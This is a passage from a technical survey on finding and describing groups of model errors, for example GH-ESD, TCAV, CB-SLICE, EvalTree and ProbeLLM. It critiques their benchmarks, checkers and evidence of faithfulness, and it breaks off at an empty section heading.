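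A description of the whole picture also doesn't identify the object the detector missed. In a street scene with a tree and a missed car, the tree may not be hiding the car.

*GH-ESD*, which Apple researchers released as SliceLens in December 2025 and later renamed, tests hypotheses on individual objects. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro generates some hypotheses from a short description of the task by listing situations in which a detector might fail, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A vision-language model also describes regions in a sample of images, and Gemini turns the recurring features into further hypotheses.

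To check a hypothesis, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, receives a picture, the coordinates of one object and a question about whether the object matches the description. The method doesn't use the written answer. It takes the numbers *z* that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" before choosing between them, and converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^z(yes) ÷ (e^z(yes) + e^z(no))

If "yes" is ahead by 2, the score is 0.88. Qwen's input doesn't include whether the detector found the object, so these scores, unlike LADDER's, don't come from the model under test.

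GH-ESD then tests whether errors become more common as the score rises. It keeps objects that score above 0.5, sorts them and moves a window along the list. It fits a straight line to the errors in each window and accepts the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. At that slope, the error rate would rise by 10 percentage points as the score went from 0.5 to 1.

The explanations that passed this test included dumpsters that look like trucks and suitcases that won't close. The method rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend. This rejection is as useful as a discovery, because distant cars are an obvious guess that a team might have acted on. There were too few examples of cars severely hidden by trees to decide.

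A single error can push the slope far above the threshold, because the test uses the steepest window and a window may contain as few as five objects. If five scores run from 0.90 to 0.94 and only the top one is an error, the slope is 20. The test can also miss a correct description, because it measures a trend rather than a performance gap. If a detector misses 90% of closed umbrellas whether they score 0.6 or 0.95, the description is right but the trend is flat.

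A stricter version that requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05 performed almost the same, with an F1 score of 0.78 against 0.77, and the results stayed stable after a correction for multiple tests. A fixed threshold on the error rate did slightly worse than the trend test, by an average of 3.7% in F1.

### A benchmark of real errors

Most earlier tests used planted failures or previously annotated attributes. The benchmark for this method, first called FeSD and now GESD, uses errors that models made without any interference. Its images, about 12,000 in all, come from COCO and two other datasets, one of driving scenes and one of faces. The researchers ran four object detectors and one segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel, and pooled the errors.

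Three experienced researchers studied the errors and wrote 42 slice definitions, 21 for detection and 21 for segmentation. The slices include people missed inside cars, paper mistaken for a book and watches missed by a model that looks for clocks. Annotators spent 1,500 hours finding the matching objects and correcting their outlines.

This is evidence that experts can describe a good number of natural failures, but it doesn't show what share of all errors they can describe. For every object outside the 42 slices, the benchmark replaces the model's prediction with the right answer, which removes any errors the experts left out. A method can therefore score well without handling the scattered or hard-to-describe errors that a real model also makes.

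For detection, precision-at-10 was as follows. The researchers adapted HiBug and FACTS, which were not designed for this task.

| Method | Precision-at-10 |
|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 0.73 |
| HiBug2 | 0.63 |
| HiBug | 0.31 |
| FACTS | 0.28 |

HiBug2 scored the same with Gemini as with a GPT model, so its lead doesn't come from the choice of language model. Working with single objects instead of whole pictures helped, raising precision-at-10 from 0.60 to 0.80 on one hypothesis about faces partly hidden by objects. In segmentation, GH-ESD averaged 0.805 and missed only one slice completely, surfboards on land.

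Most of the useful hypotheses came from Gemini's general knowledge. Alone, these hypotheses reached 0.62, while those derived from the pictures reached 0.21. HiBug2 had also found that GPT could suggest hard conditions without seeing any errors. Relying on general knowledge should work best for everyday objects, which language models have a lot of information about, and for failures that many models share, both of which the benchmark includes by design.

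### The wrong words for the right group

The researchers list the hypothesis that best recovered each expert slice, which makes it possible to compare the wording as well as the images. Most pairs agree closely, but several do not:

| Expert's description | Best hypothesis | Precision-at-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a car missed | Out-of-focus person | 0.9 |
| Outline of a partly hidden airplane drawn too large | Airplanes with custom paint jobs | 0.9 |
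| Apple company logo outlined as an apple | Partially occluded apple | 0.7 |
| Sliced carrots only partly outlined | Bunches of carrots | 0.9 |

In the airplane example, nine of the ten objects came from the right slice, but a team that followed the description would collect pictures of painted airplanes and fail to fix the errors on hidden ones. The benchmark's design may partly explain this, because all other mistakes on airplanes have been corrected, so any description that picks out airplane errors will match this slice. "Out-of-focus person" is a more understandable mistake, since people behind a windscreen may well look blurred.

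*GH-ESD* also measures the wording directly, using Gemini to judge whether each of its 102 hypotheses meant the same as one of the expert descriptions. About 74% did, and together they covered 90% of the expert slices. HiBug2 returned 3,666 slices, and the 36% that matched covered 71% of the expert slices. Gemini also wrote many of the hypotheses, and people might have judged some pairs differently.

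### How reliable is the checker?

These methods usually use another model to check a description against the images, and that model's errors can be mistaken for facts about the model under test. When a person checks the description, other people can look at the same images and disagree.

On photographs with hidden slices, where the usual setting accounted for 95% of each class, the choice of checker mattered far more than the choice of language model. GH-ESD's precision-at-10 was 0.69 when Gemini wrote the hypotheses, 0.68 with GPT-4o and 0.67 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Changing the checker gave a much wider range:

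| Checker | Precision-at-10 | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP (compares embeddings, like CLIP) | 0.51 | 0.1 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.69 | 10 seconds |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 5 minutes |

LADDER, which also compares embeddings, scored 0.54 on these photographs when GH-ESD's researchers ran it.

The form of the question also affects the score. On part of the benchmark, the researchers measured mean average precision, which is 1 if every object that belongs to a slice ranks above every object that doesn't. The score was 0.47 when they compared the model's "yes" and "no", 0.23 when they asked it for a number, and 0.18 when they also allowed "not sure".

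A poor hypothesis also lowers these numbers, so none of them measures the checker's errors alone. The checker is easiest to judge where the hypothesis was almost identical to the expert's wording. For vases without flowers, only five of the top ten objects belonged to the slice, and for closed umbrellas only six did. The wording can't explain these results, so either Qwen accepted objects that didn't fit, or the objects fitted but weren't among the errors that the annotators had recorded. Csurka and colleagues measured checking more directly. They required two models to agree on a sentence and found that this rule missed most of the true matches.

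As with SemSlicer's labels, random mistakes by the checker usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose 5% of cars are partly hidden by a tree, and a detector misses 50% of those and 10% of all others. If the checker accepts 80% of the hidden cars and 5% of the rest, fewer than half of the cars it accepts are hidden. The detector misses 28% of the accepted cars, so the measured gap is 18 points instead of 40.

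Mistakes that the checker shares with the detector are more dangerous because they can let a false hypothesis pass, as consistent mistakes by PRIME's tagger can. The GH-ESD paper argues that false matches don't produce a stable upward trend. This is reasonable if the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, but both models learned from photographs and may make mistakes on the same ones. Human labels for a random sample of the accepted objects would reveal such mistakes.

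Repair experiments offer some outside evidence about whether a description is right. Fine-tuning a detector on all bicycle pictures raised its mean average precision on bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6, and giving extra weight to pictures of bicycles partly hidden by people raised it to 33.6. However, the weighted training also used a learning rate five times as high, so the description may not account for the whole difference. In a separate comparison on Waterbirds, repairs based on slices from Domino, FACTS, LADDER and GH-ESD all raised worst-group accuracy to between 88.9% and 90.4%, and the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. A successful repair there is weak evidence about which method had the best description.

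### Experts as checkers

VISLIX, which Yan and colleagues built for object detectors, presents a written explanation for each cluster of errors and lets a human expert check it. For each error, GPT-3.5 generates up to ten rounds of questions for LLaVA, which answers them from an image of the object and its surroundings. GPT-3.5 then writes a likely cause. To limit the effect of invented details, the system summarises only the explanations closest to the cluster's average. Users can also correct the text.

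Six engineers and researchers who work on driver assistance tried the system on detectors for cars, people, chairs and dogs. One of the car detector's 13 slices consisted of errors at airports. The system attributed these to trucks and airplanes that looked like cars and to luggage carts that blocked the view. The experts agreed but also found that in some pictures the detector had correctly found a car that the human labellers had missed. In a slice about buses, one expert noticed trucks labelled as cars, set those pictures aside and rewrote the description. In both cases, experts improved an incomplete explanation by looking at the pictures.

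VISLIX gives experts less help in checking whether a cause is real. It writes explanations only for errors, so it can't show whether dim light or an obstruction is just as common among correct detections. When a user types a new hypothesis, the system compares it with these explanations, so it first retrieves only errors, then adds correct detections that lie close to them. The closer together the errors are, the fewer correct detections fall within the required distance, so a tight cluster can make the model look worse in that situation than it is. In the slice about motorcycles, precision was 12%, meaning the share of reported cars that were real, compared with 80% overall. Some of that difference may come from the distance rule.

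Olesen and colleagues tested a hypothesis in a different way, by equalising the share of chest drains between men and women. The gap between the sexes was no longer statistically significant, but a smaller test set alone can cause that, so the result doesn't prove that drains explain the whole gap. Still, the test could have contradicted the hypothesis, and it didn't need a language model to judge the explanation.

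## Concept-based audits, from concept vectors to concept bottlenecks, 2018 to 2026

A description of a failure can stay accurate on new data and still be wrong about the cause. In the chest-drain example, "women" would be such a description if fewer women than men had drains. It would pass any test on new X-rays from the same hospitals, but collecting more X-rays of women might not fix the failure.

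A description is faithful if it names something the model relied on, so that changing it would change the answer. Captions are prone to being unfaithful because the outside model that writes them usually has no information about how the classifier reached its answer. Konforti and colleagues, who introduced *CB-SLICE* in May 2026, also warn that captions may carry over the outside model's biases. InfEmbed looked for errors that were "wrong for the same reason" by tracing them to training examples, but people still had to name the reason. Concept-based audits look for the reason inside the model, using concepts people chose in advance.

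### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, represented a concept as a direction in a network's activations. For the concept "striped", a user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network up to a chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector. Some concepts needed only 30 pictures from a search engine.

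The method, TCAV, then measures how a small step in that direction would affect the network's score for a class:

sensitivity = ∇h(a) · v

Here, a is the layer's activations for one picture, h is the class score, and v is the concept vector. If the sensitivity of "zebra" to "striped" is positive, moving the activations slightly toward "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures with a positive sensitivity.

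Even a meaningless set of pictures will produce a vector. The researchers therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. Even a concept that matters little can pass this test. If the 500 scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, an average of 0.53 would be enough. The score also measures how many pictures a concept affects, but not how strongly.

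Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs with class names written on them, varying the share of wrong names for each network. They then tested the networks on photographs without the writing to see which had relied on it, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty crowd workers who looked at heatmaps of important pixels correctly judged whether the image or the writing mattered more only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

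TCAV was also tested on a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 and often graded mild cases as moderate. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm more typical of moderate disease. A doctor who saw the result wanted the model to give that sign less weight. The weight given to that sign is a plausible reason for the error, but the researchers already knew about the error and supplied the list of concepts. The score also covers all mild cases, including those the model graded correctly, so TCAV can't find a failing group by itself.

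*Explaining Explainability* (2024) found three problems with concept vectors. Vectors for the same concept can lead to conflicting conclusions in different layers, mix in associated concepts, and depend on where in the picture the concept appears.

### Which concept would correct the mistake?

*Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) applied concept vectors to individual mistakes. The method searches for a small set of concepts that would correct a misclassification if the picture had more or less of them. For a zebra that the network misclassifies as an African hunting dog, the result might be more "stripes" and less "polka dots".

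The researchers built a bank of 170 concepts from about 100 positive and 100 negative pictures each, and dropped two that the network's embedding could not separate well. The search chooses a weight for each concept to minimise

loss(y, t(b + Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ)) + α|w|₁ + β|w|₂

where b is the picture's embedding, cᵢ is a concept vector, t is the last part of the network and y is the right answer. The last two terms keep the weights small and push most of them to zero. Limits on each weight stop the search from adding a concept that is already present, removing one that is absent or adding more of a concept than the training pictures ever showed. Without these limits, a simpler version recommended adding water to a picture of a dog that was already in water.

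To test the method, Abid and colleagues trained 20 animal classifiers, each with one class that always appeared with the same object or setting, such as dogs in snow. They then ran the method on misclassified pictures without that feature. The planted feature was among the top three concepts for 95% of the pictures, compared with 4% when the method was run on the same pictures with a control classifier that had no planted link. This is good evidence of faithfulness, because the method's answer changed when the classifier changed. A captioning model that received only the pictures would return the same words for both classifiers.

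The medical tests had no such control. A collapsed-lung classifier had trained only on frontal X-rays, and the researchers ran the method on 150 side views that it got wrong. The method identified "lateral view" as the concept to remove in all 150. But the researchers had chosen the images for that property, so the result doesn't show how often the method would correctly choose something else. In another test, a skin classifier's training data included 24 pictures of allergic contact dermatitis on dark skin and 259 on the lightest skin. The method listed dark skin among the top three concepts to reduce for 23 of the 24 test images of dark skin it examined. However, the classifier was right only 20% of the time across its 114 conditions, so it probably failed on many of those images for other reasons.

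These explanations also apply to single pictures or to batches that a user has put together. They don't divide a model's errors into groups.

### CB-SLICE

CB-SLICE combines slice discovery with explanation by working on a concept bottleneck model. In this kind of model, a concept predictor estimates the probability of each named concept in a picture, such as "black bill" or "lake", and a label predictor then chooses the class from those concepts alone. A person can also perform an intervention, which means overwriting one predicted concept to see how the answer changes.

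CB-SLICE begins by looking for concepts that are prone to cause errors. For every misclassified picture it sets each concept to absent and then to present, and calculates

score = (1 − ĉ) × KL(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉ × KL(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ)

where ĉ is the predicted probability of the concept, ŷ is the original set of class probabilities, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the class probabilities after the two interventions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another and is zero if nothing has changed.

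Suppose a model gives a land bird by a lake an 80% probability of being a waterbird. It predicts "medium size" with probability 0.6, which is wrong, and "lake" with probability 0.95, which is right. Reversing either concept would lower the waterbird probability to 30%, a divergence of 0.58. In the experiments, the label predictor receives only yes-or-no values, so setting a concept to the value it already has doesn't change the prediction. Each concept's score is therefore the probability of the opposite value times the divergence, which is 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.23 for "medium size" and 0.05 × 0.58 = 0.03 for "lake".

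The score is higher for concepts that affect the answer and that the model is unsure about. It does not use the true concept labels, so a confident mistake can get a low score. If the model had predicted "medium size" with probability 0.99, the score would be less than 0.01.

CB-SLICE averages the scores over each class's misclassified pictures and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class. It converts these concepts' probabilities to log-odds and clusters the misclassified pictures with a mixture model. Two extra terms in the objective favour clusters whose members have the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. The bird in the example would tend to be grouped with other lakeside birds that the model had wrongly predicted to be medium-sized.

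To name a cluster, CB-SLICE intervenes on each concept again, this time measuring the change in cluster membership. Suppose changing "medium size" lowers the probability that a bird belongs to its cluster from 0.9 to 0.2, while changing "black bill" lowers it only to 0.88. "Medium size" then becomes a keyword. CB-SLICE also records whether the model predicted each keyword's concept as present or absent, and whether that prediction was correct. The keywords are the concepts that most affect cluster membership, which may differ from those that caused the errors. Limiting the clustering to error-prone concepts makes this mismatch less likely but doesn't rule it out.

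### How well it recovered known slices

Konforti and colleagues used four datasets with two known error slices each: birds on unusual backgrounds, celebrity portraits, cats and dogs indoors or outdoors, and pairs of handwritten digits that the model has to add up. These are the precision-at-10 scores when the concept predictor was trained before the label predictor:

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 |
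|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Celebrity portraits | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Digit pairs | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

With both stages trained together, CB-SLICE scored 0.83, 0.84, 0.91 and 1.00.

The comparison favours CB-SLICE. It returned 7 to 16 groups per dataset, while Domino returned 2 to 7, so CB-SLICE had more chances to match each true slice. CB-SLICE also trains on concept labels that include the attributes defining the true slices, such as "lake" and "forest". HiBug2 received these labels too, but Domino and GEORGE did not.

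Clustering only the errors also helps. The published accuracies imply that about 28 of the 31 land birds that the first Waterbirds model misclassified were on water, and about 23 of the 84 misclassified waterbirds were on land. Returning all the misclassified land birds as one group and all the misclassified waterbirds as another would therefore give an average precision of about 0.59, far better than GEORGE or HiBug2. Only the rise from 0.59 to 0.78 reflects the rest of CB-SLICE's procedure.

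CB-SLICE also did well on a second measure, the share of the whole matched group that belongs to the true slice, scoring from 0.66 to 0.95. A small, pure group can score high on this measure even if it misses most of the slice.

### Land birds on water

One Waterbirds failure is usually described as "land birds on water". This group meets the 10-point margin for an error slice, because the jointly trained model recognised 80.6% of these birds and 99.7% of land birds on land. But the description is too broad to explain the failure, since the model recognised most of the birds it covers.

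CB-SLICE found a narrower pattern in one group of misclassified land birds, where the model had wrongly predicted "medium size" and the background was a lake. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds, and none of the medium-sized birds by a lake are land birds, so the two concepts together pointed strongly to the wrong answer. For another group of misclassified land birds, CB-SLICE's keywords included "medium size", "no small size" and "no black bill", while the captioning methods returned background words such as "beach" and "ocean".

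How a team describes a failure affects how it tries to fix it. A team that blames the water background would collect more pictures of land birds on water, while one that blames the size prediction might improve the size labels or add land birds whose size is easy to misjudge.

The background may still be part of the reason. The concept predictor receives the whole picture, and about 85% of the training birds on water were waterbirds, so it could have learned to predict "medium size" partly from the water. The researchers could test this by comparing how often the model makes this size mistake on water and on land. They could also correct the predicted size for each failing picture and count how many answers become right. The paper reports neither result. The evidence is also limited, because the model misclassified only about 30 land birds on water, and this group contains only some of them.

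The digit experiments show more clearly what an outside caption would miss. In one group, the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2 and gave the sum as 5 instead of 6. In another, it read both 1s correctly but gave the wrong sum, because nearly all the pairs of 1s in training were red and these were not. The remedy for the first error is more varied training examples of 3, and the remedy for the second is more pairs of 1s that aren't red.

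Konforti and colleagues judged newly found groups, such as the misread 3s, only by inspecting them. These groups contain only pictures that the model misclassified, so they have the selection problem that Plumb and colleagues described, and the keywords still need to be tested on new pictures.

### The bottleneck changes the model

Most models in use have no concept bottleneck. Their owners would have to train one for the audit, and its failures may differ from those of the original. The accuracies of the ordinary networks and bottleneck models in the same study suggest that the difference can be large:

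| Group | Ordinary network | Bottleneck, stages trained in turn | Bottleneck, stages trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 75.0% | 47.7% | 63.6% |
| Blond men | 95.6% | 76.9% | 69.8% |
| Cats outdoors | 68.0% | 56.0% | 38.0% |
| Pairs of 1s not in red | 35.7% | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary network was only 3.3 points less accurate on blond men than on other men, which would not count as an error slice at the 10-point margin. With a bottleneck, the gap grew to about 20 points or more. An audit of the bottleneck model would correctly describe that model's weakness on blond men, which the ordinary network barely has.

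### Incomplete lists and wrong labels

A concept-based audit can attribute failures only to concepts on its list. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the example of a model that has to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales". A list is complete only if the picture adds no information about the answer once the concepts are known. Espinosa Zarlenga, who also worked on CB-SLICE, argues that lists are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need.

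A model with an incomplete list of concepts can lose accuracy, or it can pass extra information through the concepts it has, which is called leakage. For example, slightly different probabilities for "lake" might encode information about the bird's shape. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces leakage to the same gap between the concepts and the answer. The yes-or-no values in CB-SLICE's experiments limit leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary for accuracy, but points out that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions.

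A missing concept can also lead to a misleading answer. When Abid and colleagues left the planted concept out of their bank, their method returned similar or frequently co-occurring concepts. These are useful hints, but a user could not tell that the real cause was missing from the bank.

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, randomly reversed concept labels in a dataset covering 200 bird species. Accuracy fell from 74.3% with clean labels to 50.4% with 20% of the labels wrong, and to 4.0% with 40% wrong. About 23% of the concepts caused most of this drop. With 20% of the labels wrong, the model predicted those concepts correctly only 66.5% of the time, compared with 99.0% for the others. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that mattered most to the model's answer all belonged to this group.

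Noisy training labels also made interventions less reliable. Correcting every concept by hand brought accuracy to 99.8% with clean training labels but only 53.1% with 40% noise, because the label predictor had also learned the wrong rules. CB-SLICE depends on interventions to identify error-prone concepts, so noisy training labels could mislead it even if an auditor later corrected the concepts.

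To avoid the cost of expert labels, many teams have a vision-language model label the concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with those from people. On birds, the best labelling model had a precision of 97% and found 90% of the concepts present, but on celebrity portraits the best figures were 69% and 67%. Bottleneck models trained on the machine labels still predicted a celebrity's sex with F1 scores of at least 0.95, even though their average AUC for the concepts was between 0.32 and 0.51, no better than guessing.

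Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied bottlenecks that developers add to an existing network to avoid training a new one. They used drawings of simple shapes so that they knew the true concepts in each one. A bottleneck trained on labels from an object detector classified the drawings almost perfectly. They then replaced its label predictor with the correct rule for mapping concepts to classes, and accuracy fell to 4%, barely above the 3% expected from guessing. The original label predictor had learned to use concept scores that did not measure the concepts they were named after. On a standard set of photographs, random directions gave nearly the same accuracy as named concepts.

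In the same drawings, random errors in 25% of the labels did little harm, and the bottleneck still predicted 98% of the concepts correctly. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that random errors can cancel out, while consistent errors, such as labelling a boat wherever there is water, teach the model a false concept. Park and colleagues found random errors much more damaging, probably because their task had many rare concepts and few pictures of each. If a concept is present in 5% of pictures and 20% of labels are wrong at random, about five in six of the "present" labels are false.

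These results weaken CB-SLICE's main advantage over captions. In the cat and dog experiments, CLIP supplied the concept labels, so the words came partly from an outside model. A team would have to check a sample of concept predictions by hand, because high accuracy would not show whether the bottleneck had learned the concepts properly.

### Features without a concept list

In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) avoid concept labels by using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's activations into many features, only a few of which are strongly active for any one image. They applied it to CLIP and trained the features partly to predict whether CLIP would make a mistake. This approach doesn't need a concept bottleneck or a list of concepts, but people have to name the features afterwards.

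That was often difficult. The researchers took the 5% of features with the highest average activation and looked at the ten pictures that activated each one most. Only 25.5% of these 2,458 features had pictures that shared a concept consistent with a class, such as an acoustic guitar or a pool table. The share of features that people can describe could be higher, because a feature for blur or lighting would fail this test even if its meaning were obvious.

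The features also changed when CLIP made mistakes. Ma and colleagues found that 703 of the 1,000 most frequently active features were specific to particular classes for correctly classified pictures, compared with 586 for ordinary misclassified ones. When they corrupted pictures of triumphal arches, for example, a feature for the underside of the arch was no longer among the most active in the pictures that CLIP misclassified. A description of such an error would have to name what the model failed to detect, which a caption of the visible scene would not reveal. However, the comparison doesn't show that the missing features caused the mistakes, because pictures that are hard to classify may also activate fewer class-specific features.

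## Describing where large language models fail, 2025 to 2026

Auditors can sort an image classifier's mistakes by class, because every image has a right answer from a fixed list. A large language model answers open questions, which have no such list, so the natural way to group its mistakes is by the skills and topics the questions involve, such as trigonometry or proofreading. One question may need several skills.

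New test cases are easier to get for language models than for image models. A hospital that suspects that its X-ray model misses untreated collapsed lungs has to find more such patients, but a team that suspects that its language model is weak at geometry can have another model write a hundred geometry questions in minutes. Grading is harder, because a correct answer can take many forms and some requests have no single correct answer. Researchers often use a second language model as the grader, and its mistakes can look like weaknesses in the model being tested.

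### Weakness profiles

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the weakness profile, a list describing the abilities on which a language model scores poorly. Its first example is GPT-4o mini on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The model correctly answered 75.1% of questions that involved counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that involved analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

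EvalTree first sorts the benchmark's questions into a tree of abilities:

1. GPT-4o mini reads each question with its correct solution and writes a phrase for the ability it requires, leaving out the details of the question.
2. An embedding model computes an embedding of each phrase.
3. The k-means algorithm divides the questions into two to ten clusters, using whichever number separates them best. It then divides each cluster in the same way, and stops when no further division separates the questions well.
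4. Working up from the individual questions, GPT-4o mini summarises the descriptions below each branching point, or node, in a single phrase.

None of these steps uses the tested model's answers, so each node includes the questions the model got right as well as those it got wrong.

To produce a profile, the user chooses an accuracy threshold and EvalTree works down from the top of the tree. At each node, it calculates how likely the model would be to get so few answers right if its true accuracy were at the threshold. The node passes this test if the probability is below 5%. EvalTree reports the node only if every branch directly below it with at least 20 questions also passes. Otherwise it looks further down.

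Suppose the threshold is 60% and a model gets 45 of 100 geometry questions right. If its true accuracy were 60%, the probability of scoring that low would be about 0.2%, so geometry passes the test for a weakness. But the model got 25 of the 40 questions about areas right and only 20 of the 60 about circles. Areas fail the test, so EvalTree doesn't report "geometry". It moves down the tree and reports "circles", provided that the larger branches below circles also pass.

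A reported node can contain as few as five questions. With a threshold of 50%, five wrong answers out of five are enough for a node to be reported, although a model with a true accuracy of 50% would get all five wrong 3% of the time. Zeng and colleagues do not correct for testing many nodes, but they suggest allowing for this when choosing the threshold.

### Profiles on questions held back

Zeng and colleagues built profiles from 4,000 MATH questions and checked them on another 1,000. They also used 10,000 real chatbot requests from the WildChat collection, 8,000 to build profiles and 2,000 to check them. GPT-4o mini picked out the test questions that required each described ability, and the researchers measured how well the tested model did on them. Checking the profiles on separate questions avoids the selection effect.

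The EvalTree paper compares EvalTree with two earlier methods, TextDiff and QualEval. TextDiff shows GPT-4o 50 questions that the model being tested got wrong and 50 that it got right, asks for 20 possible weaknesses, and keeps those on which the tested model scores lowest. QualEval has a language model write a flat list of 20 abilities and assigns each question to two of them. Models consistently scored lower on the weaknesses that EvalTree described than on those from the other two methods. When each method returned 20 weaknesses, TextDiff cost about 20 times as much to run as EvalTree, and QualEval about eight times as much.

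These are some of the weaknesses that the methods reported for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model:

| Method | Described ability | Accuracy on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | Polynomial equations and their complex roots | 16.7% |
| EvalTree | Recursive relationships and sequences | 25.0% |
| TextDiff | Complex trigonometric equations | 11.1% |
| TextDiff | Matrices and determinants | 60.0% |
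| QualEval | Optimisation and inequalities | 22.2% |
| QualEval | Logical reasoning and problem-solving strategies | 48.9% |

The description "Logical reasoning and problem-solving strategies" could fit much of a mathematics benchmark, so accuracy on the questions it fits can't be far from the overall average. Some narrower descriptions probably fit very few questions. An accuracy of 11.1%, for example, could mean one right answer out of nine.

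GPT-4o mini both labels the abilities and decides which test questions require them, so if it makes the same mistake in both steps, a wrong description can go undetected. PRIME's tagger has the same problem.

To measure how many weaknesses each method missed, the researchers simulated the answers of an imaginary model with ten planted weaknesses. The model answered 70% of questions correctly when they involved none of these weaknesses. In the most severe version, this fell to 14% for questions that involved one and 2.8% for questions that involved two. EvalTree recovered the planted weaknesses more accurately than the other methods at most profile lengths. EvalTree also found a weakness in using Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots, while TextDiff and QualEval returned broader descriptions of polynomials or equations. Like other tests with planted failures,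 this one can't show how many real weaknesses have a description.

The best evidence that weaknesses persist on new questions comes from separate benchmarks. The researchers used a tree built from MATH to sort questions from CollegeMath, and a tree built from WildChat to sort two other collections of chatbot requests. They placed each question by moving down the tree to the nearest cluster at every level. Models generally scored below the chosen threshold on questions in weak nodes, and lowering the threshold generally selected questions on which they did worse. This shows that weak regions of the tree remain weak on new data, but it doesn't test the nodes' descriptions, because the placement relies on embeddings instead.

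Profiles also helped with training. GPT-4o mini wrote practice questions for Llama 3.1 8B, and those based on EvalTree's profile raised Llama's accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as those based on a general description of mathematical ability.

### ProbeLLM

A profile built from a benchmark can't include an ability that the benchmark doesn't test. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that writes new questions and concentrates on areas where the model has already failed.

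ProbeLLM starts from benchmark questions that the model got wrong and grows two search trees from them. In the "Macro" tree, a language model sees examples of the topics covered so far and writes a question on a different one. In the "Micro" tree, it makes a small change to an existing question, such as replacing a name or a property. Each new question becomes a branch of the one it came from. To decide where to add the next question, ProbeLLM gives each branch a score:

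score = failures ÷ tries + β × √(log(tries under the parent) ÷ tries)

The first term favours branches where the model often fails, and the second favours branches that the search has rarely tried. Suppose β is 0.5 and the search has tried 24 questions under one parent. Branch A has 12 failures in 20 tries and scores 0.80. Branch B has 2 failures in 4 tries and scores 0.95, so the search continues with B, even though its failure rate is lower. The search uses the same rule to choose between the Macro and Micro trees.

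If the answer key is wrong, a correct response will count as a failure. ProbeLLM therefore writes only questions with a definite answer, and the model that writes them can run Python code or search the web to find that answer. GPT-5.2 then compares the tested model's response with the key.

ProbeLLM then groups the individual failures. Grouping by topic alone would mix different kinds of mistake, so GPT-5.2 writes a short description of how each response was wrong, and ProbeLLM embeds the description together with the question. Edisa similarly added the size of a classifier's error to its clustering. ProbeLLM uses the HDBSCAN algorithm to find dense groups of failures and leave out the scattered ones.

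Finally, a language model describes each group. For larger groups, it receives a few failures from the centre and a few from the edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right. The pairs help keep the description from being too broad. For example, "converting time zones" would be too broad if a model fails to convert times across midnight but succeeds within a single day.

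### How much of the failure ProbeLLM describes

Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on 12 models, with 100 new questions for each of five benchmarks. The models got between 31% and 90% of the questions wrong, depending on the model and the benchmark. The failures also formed more groups than the models' failures on the original benchmarks did:

| Tested model | Groups, original benchmarks | Groups, ProbeLLM | ProbeLLM failures in no group |
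|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 11 | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 19 | 37.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 18 | 37.5% |

For Llama, the groups contained about 240 failures in both cases, so the higher count reflects more varied failures and not just more of them.

The last column gives an estimate of the share of a language model's failures that ProbeLLM found but left without a description. Such estimates are rare. The share ranged from 32% to 51% across the five models with published figures, and a team that read only the descriptions would learn nothing about those failures. Two earlier methods left 61% and 77% of Llama's failures ungrouped. These shares depend partly on the clustering settings, and a failure outside every group might still have an obvious explanation.

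Five people with a background in computer science checked samples of the output. They judged about 94% of the questions answerable and about 94% of the answer keys correct, and they agreed with all of GPT-5.2's grading in the sample. When they saw four failures from one group and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They rated the descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness to the examples, specificity and usefulness.

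These results show that the groups are coherent and that the descriptions fit them, but not how often a model fails on other questions that match a description. In Johnson and colleagues' study of images, coherence did not predict how often a model failed on other images that matched a description.

### A questioner trained to find failures

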